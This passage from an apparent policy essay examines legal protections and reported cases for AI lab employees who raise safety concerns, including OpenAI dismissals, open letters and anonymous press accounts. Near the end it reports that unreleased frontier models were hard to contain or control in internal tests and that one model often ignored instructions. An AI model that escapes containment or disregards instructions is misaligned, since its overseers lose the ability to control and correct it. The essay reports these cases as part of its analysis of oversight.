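The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover federal employees who talk to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids the disclosure, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to take marshals off some overnight flights. S. 1792 uses that act's test for danger but leaves out its protection for going public.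 There is a reasonable argument for leaving it out, since a lab employee may hold trade secrets or instructions for misuse, but limits on what she may disclose could address much of that risk.

Article 15 of the EU directive protects an employee who goes public in two main situations. The first is when she has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and has seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The second is when she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that such a report has little prospect of success. The tester with ten days left could not wait three months, so she would have to rely on imminent danger.

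The EU directive normally expects an employee who has told only her managers and the board to try an authority before going public. De George would let her go public at that point. The directive's approach seems right for AI, because an authority can often check a claim and press the company without revealing the details to thieves or competitors.

UK law is closer to De George here. A worker who has already told her employer much the same information may take it outside the company, provided she reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in all the circumstances. Tribunals consider whom she told and how serious the matter was. If the matter is exceptionally serious, she need not have told her employer first. These rules are flexible, but she may not learn whether a tribunal agrees with her until long after she has lost her job.

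### What the employee can recover

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than Mitchell feared in her Senate testimony. The employee has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. EU law requires even less of the employee, who only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The employer then has to prove that it acted for justified reasons.

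Under S. 1792, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. No contract could force her into arbitration, where a private decision-maker settles the dispute, usually out of public view. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

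Double back pay may not fully compensate a lab employee, because much of her pay comes in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one lost year would come to roughly $480,000–$620,000, about what an engineer would have earned that year with her shares included. She might also get nothing for shares that would have vested later. A court could plausibly exclude equity, since a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence would fix part of the problem by explicitly defining equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

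They name two other gaps in the federal proposals. One is that the proposals make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against someone who has already reported, but don't stop a company from writing one. An employee who doesn't know the agreement is void may never speak up. The Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this in finance with Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding a report, including by contract, and has led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would have been relevant to OpenAI's exit papers.

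The other gap is that the proposals cover only people the company pays. An academic who tests a model unpaid has no protection if the company cuts off her access after a bad result. Gitau and colleagues also point to staff at independent testing organisations, who don't work for the lab but may see it misreport their results, and to foreign employees, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

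### What the companies promise

Whistleblower laws offer almost no protection to employees who criticise their company's published plans, because they aren't disclosing hidden wrongdoing. These employees have to rely mostly on their employer's promises.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to the first "Right to Warn" principle, on freedom to criticise. In it, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause for most people in May 2024. Neither step prevents the companies from dismissing employees who criticise them.

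The companies have done less on the second principle, an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent body. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and recognises the right to go to government agencies. Under the 2024 Anthropic policy, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, or to the board if the report was about that executive. Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. It bans retaliation and tells people to speak up, but it was written for ordinary misconduct. None of these documents sets up a single channel that also reaches independent AI experts.

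Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement supports part of the third principle, on open criticism. The fourth principle would protect employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail. None of the three companies accepted it in these documents. This is unsurprising, because accepting it would mean agreeing in advance to tolerate leaks, including some that turn out to be mistaken.

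Companies can also rewrite their policies whenever they like. SB 53 limits this a little, because a large developer that breaks its published safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company put its reporting promises in that framework, the attorney general could enforce them until the company removed them.

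## What happened when AI lab employees used each route?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised safety concerns. The company denied each time that this was why, and all five dispute its account. Meanwhile, more than a thousand AI employees have signed a public letter about slowing AI development, and nearly all seem to have kept their jobs.

### Telling the leadership

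Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a 2023 memo in which he called OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and research secrets. He first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to some board members, and he said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so.

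OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* gives the company's reason as leaking confidential information, and says it fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for the same reason. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about future safety measures. He said he had removed a sensitive detail and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

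If Aschenbrenner is right, he took his concern up the company in the order De George recommended, and it counted against him. Saunders's later Senate testimony about security gaps makes the memo's main claim more plausible, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him. Company politics may also have played a part. The Decoder describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

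Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team, was not accused of leaking. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. She worried about harm to users and doubted the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, telling her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

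Outsiders can't tell from the order of events whether OpenAI removed the executive for misconduct or used the complaint as cover for removing a critic of the launch. It would help to know how OpenAI treated similar complaints against people who had supported the launch.

### Complaining to a regulator

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Such terms would probably have violated Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

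The whistleblowers went to an agency that could punish the company for its private contracts. They stayed anonymous, which presumably limited the personal consequences. Most safety concerns fall much less clearly within an existing regulator's powers.

Three months later, OpenAI published the policy that recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. The complaint may have contributed, but senators and the press were also putting pressure on OpenAI. The SEC does not normally confirm its inquiries, so the complaint's own effect is hard to judge.

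### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

OpenAI's most disputed dismissals followed the Hugging Face break-in. After disclosing the break-in in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

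All three also criticised the industry publicly while still at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), Balesni posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak, whose job at OpenAI ended about three weeks later, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

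On 1 October OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that some of this involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

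OpenAI called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. Between the letter and their own posts, each gave a separate account:

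- Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, and he said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to humans. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
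- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied being the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had undermined their own work. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

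Both accounts have gaps. OpenAI gave no example of a violation when it defended the dismissals. It may have had good reasons, since an example could reveal the information it wanted to protect or lead to a lawsuit. But without an example, outsiders can't check its claim of "clear policies", and the researchers say that some of the policies were still changing. Outsiders also have mostly the researchers' own word for what they shared, and the researchers could have broken a rule while acting in good faith. METR, which knows what Korbak told its staff, declined to comment to NPR.

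Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the letter on slowing AI development without losing their jobs. This is fairly weak evidence for the company's version, because a company could discourage dissent by dismissing a few prominent critics.

The case is also a poor test of graduated disclosure, because neither side describes someone who raised a danger internally, got no answer and then took it to an independent body. Korbak and Balesni were already working with outsiders, and the dispute is about what they could share. Aschenbrenner's case was similar, since he too said he had removed sensitive material from a document before sharing it and thought this was normal. An employee who wants outside advice should probably first get written permission for each kind of information, even if colleagues have always managed without it.

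The advice to get permission doesn't help much when the concern is about the people who would give it. SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who deliberately took a warning to METR would probably have had no protection under that law.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the risks of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but the argument holds even if OpenAI told the truth, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the punishment. No outside body has published a finding on whether it did so fairly.

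### OpenAI's outside assessors

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". They feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

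On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR, so its relationship with METR survived. But these organisations have much less access than an employee does. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

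Apollo Research, one of the four, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

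These conditions make the assessors nearly useless to an employee who wants to report a concern without her employer finding out. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for an anonymous route to an independent expert body, and this arrangement falls far short of that. An engineer who believes her team hid a failed test, and who isn't pre-approved, would have to identify herself to the company before she could discuss it properly with Apollo. OpenAI could then refuse to confirm what she said.

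As safeguards, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is worth having, with credible partners, but that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

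### Speaking in public

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them, or about a third, worked at OpenAI. The letter was public criticism that did not depend on confidential information. Signing with so many others also made each person harder to single out.

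Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

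Coxon quit his job and said he was leaving the industry. Fortune does not report whether he first raised his concerns inside Anthropic, and he did not answer its questions. Whether he went to Anthropic first would matter more if he had published confidential test results, but he only criticised the companies' strategy.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Other Anthropic employees also endorsed Coxon's warning. Their remarks were at least as damaging to Anthropic as most of what the dismissed OpenAI researchers had posted, but there is no report that Anthropic punished any of them.

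Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that September, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon may not have prompted either move. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to Coxon's resignation, and the break-in could easily have prompted Amodei and Sanders to act without him.

Employee pressure has had more specific effects at OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company towards supporting state regulation. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but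 said the technology's rapid progress drove the company's positions.

Curi traces this influence to a shortage of top researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that needs such people has a strong reason to tolerate their criticism, but much less reason to tolerate the same criticism from a junior tester. Hubinger's experience may therefore be a poor guide to what a junior tester can expect.

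### Talking to the press anonymously

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

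The employees' fears are opinions, but how an unreleased model behaved in a test is normally confidential. So the article probably includes disclosures of confidential information as well as public criticism, unless the companies had already released or approved those details. Readers also can't tell whether the employees had first raised their concerns with their managers or a regulator.

Anonymity protects the employees but makes their claims harder to check, because nobody outside Axios can ask them which tests they saw or whether a colleague has since fixed the problem. Still, the article got both companies to respond, though neither committed to much. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

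### The cases nobody hears about

News coverage has the same selection problem as the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, because reporters write about internal escalation mostly when it ends in a dismissal or resignation.

Suppose employees at one company raise 1,000 concerns in a year, and the company dismisses five of the people who raised them. The press reports three of those dismissals and one of the other 995 cases. Dismissals would then make up 75% of the reported cases, although the true rate is 0.5%. If the company dismissed 50 people instead, and the press still reported three in five dismissals and one other case, the true rate would be ten times higher, but the share among reported cases would rise only to 97%. The share of public cases that end in dismissal is therefore almost worthless as a measure of how risky it is to speak up.

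All five people discussed here worked at OpenAI, which could mean that it treats critics worse than its competitors do. But reporters also watch OpenAI very closely, and its employees may talk to them more. So the absence of similar public dismissals at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is only weak evidence that people there can speak safely.

Public cases also leave out employees who lost a promotion, left quietly or never spoke up because they had seen a colleague escorted out by security. Dismissals could therefore be much rarer than they appear from the news, and fear of speaking up much more common.

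Successful internal escalation can be just as hard to see. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026 after finding that it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Presumably someone inside the company raised those results and someone with authority acted on them. Internal escalation may have worked here, but we don't know who spoke up, whether anyone resisted, or how often escalation works without leading to a cancelled launch.
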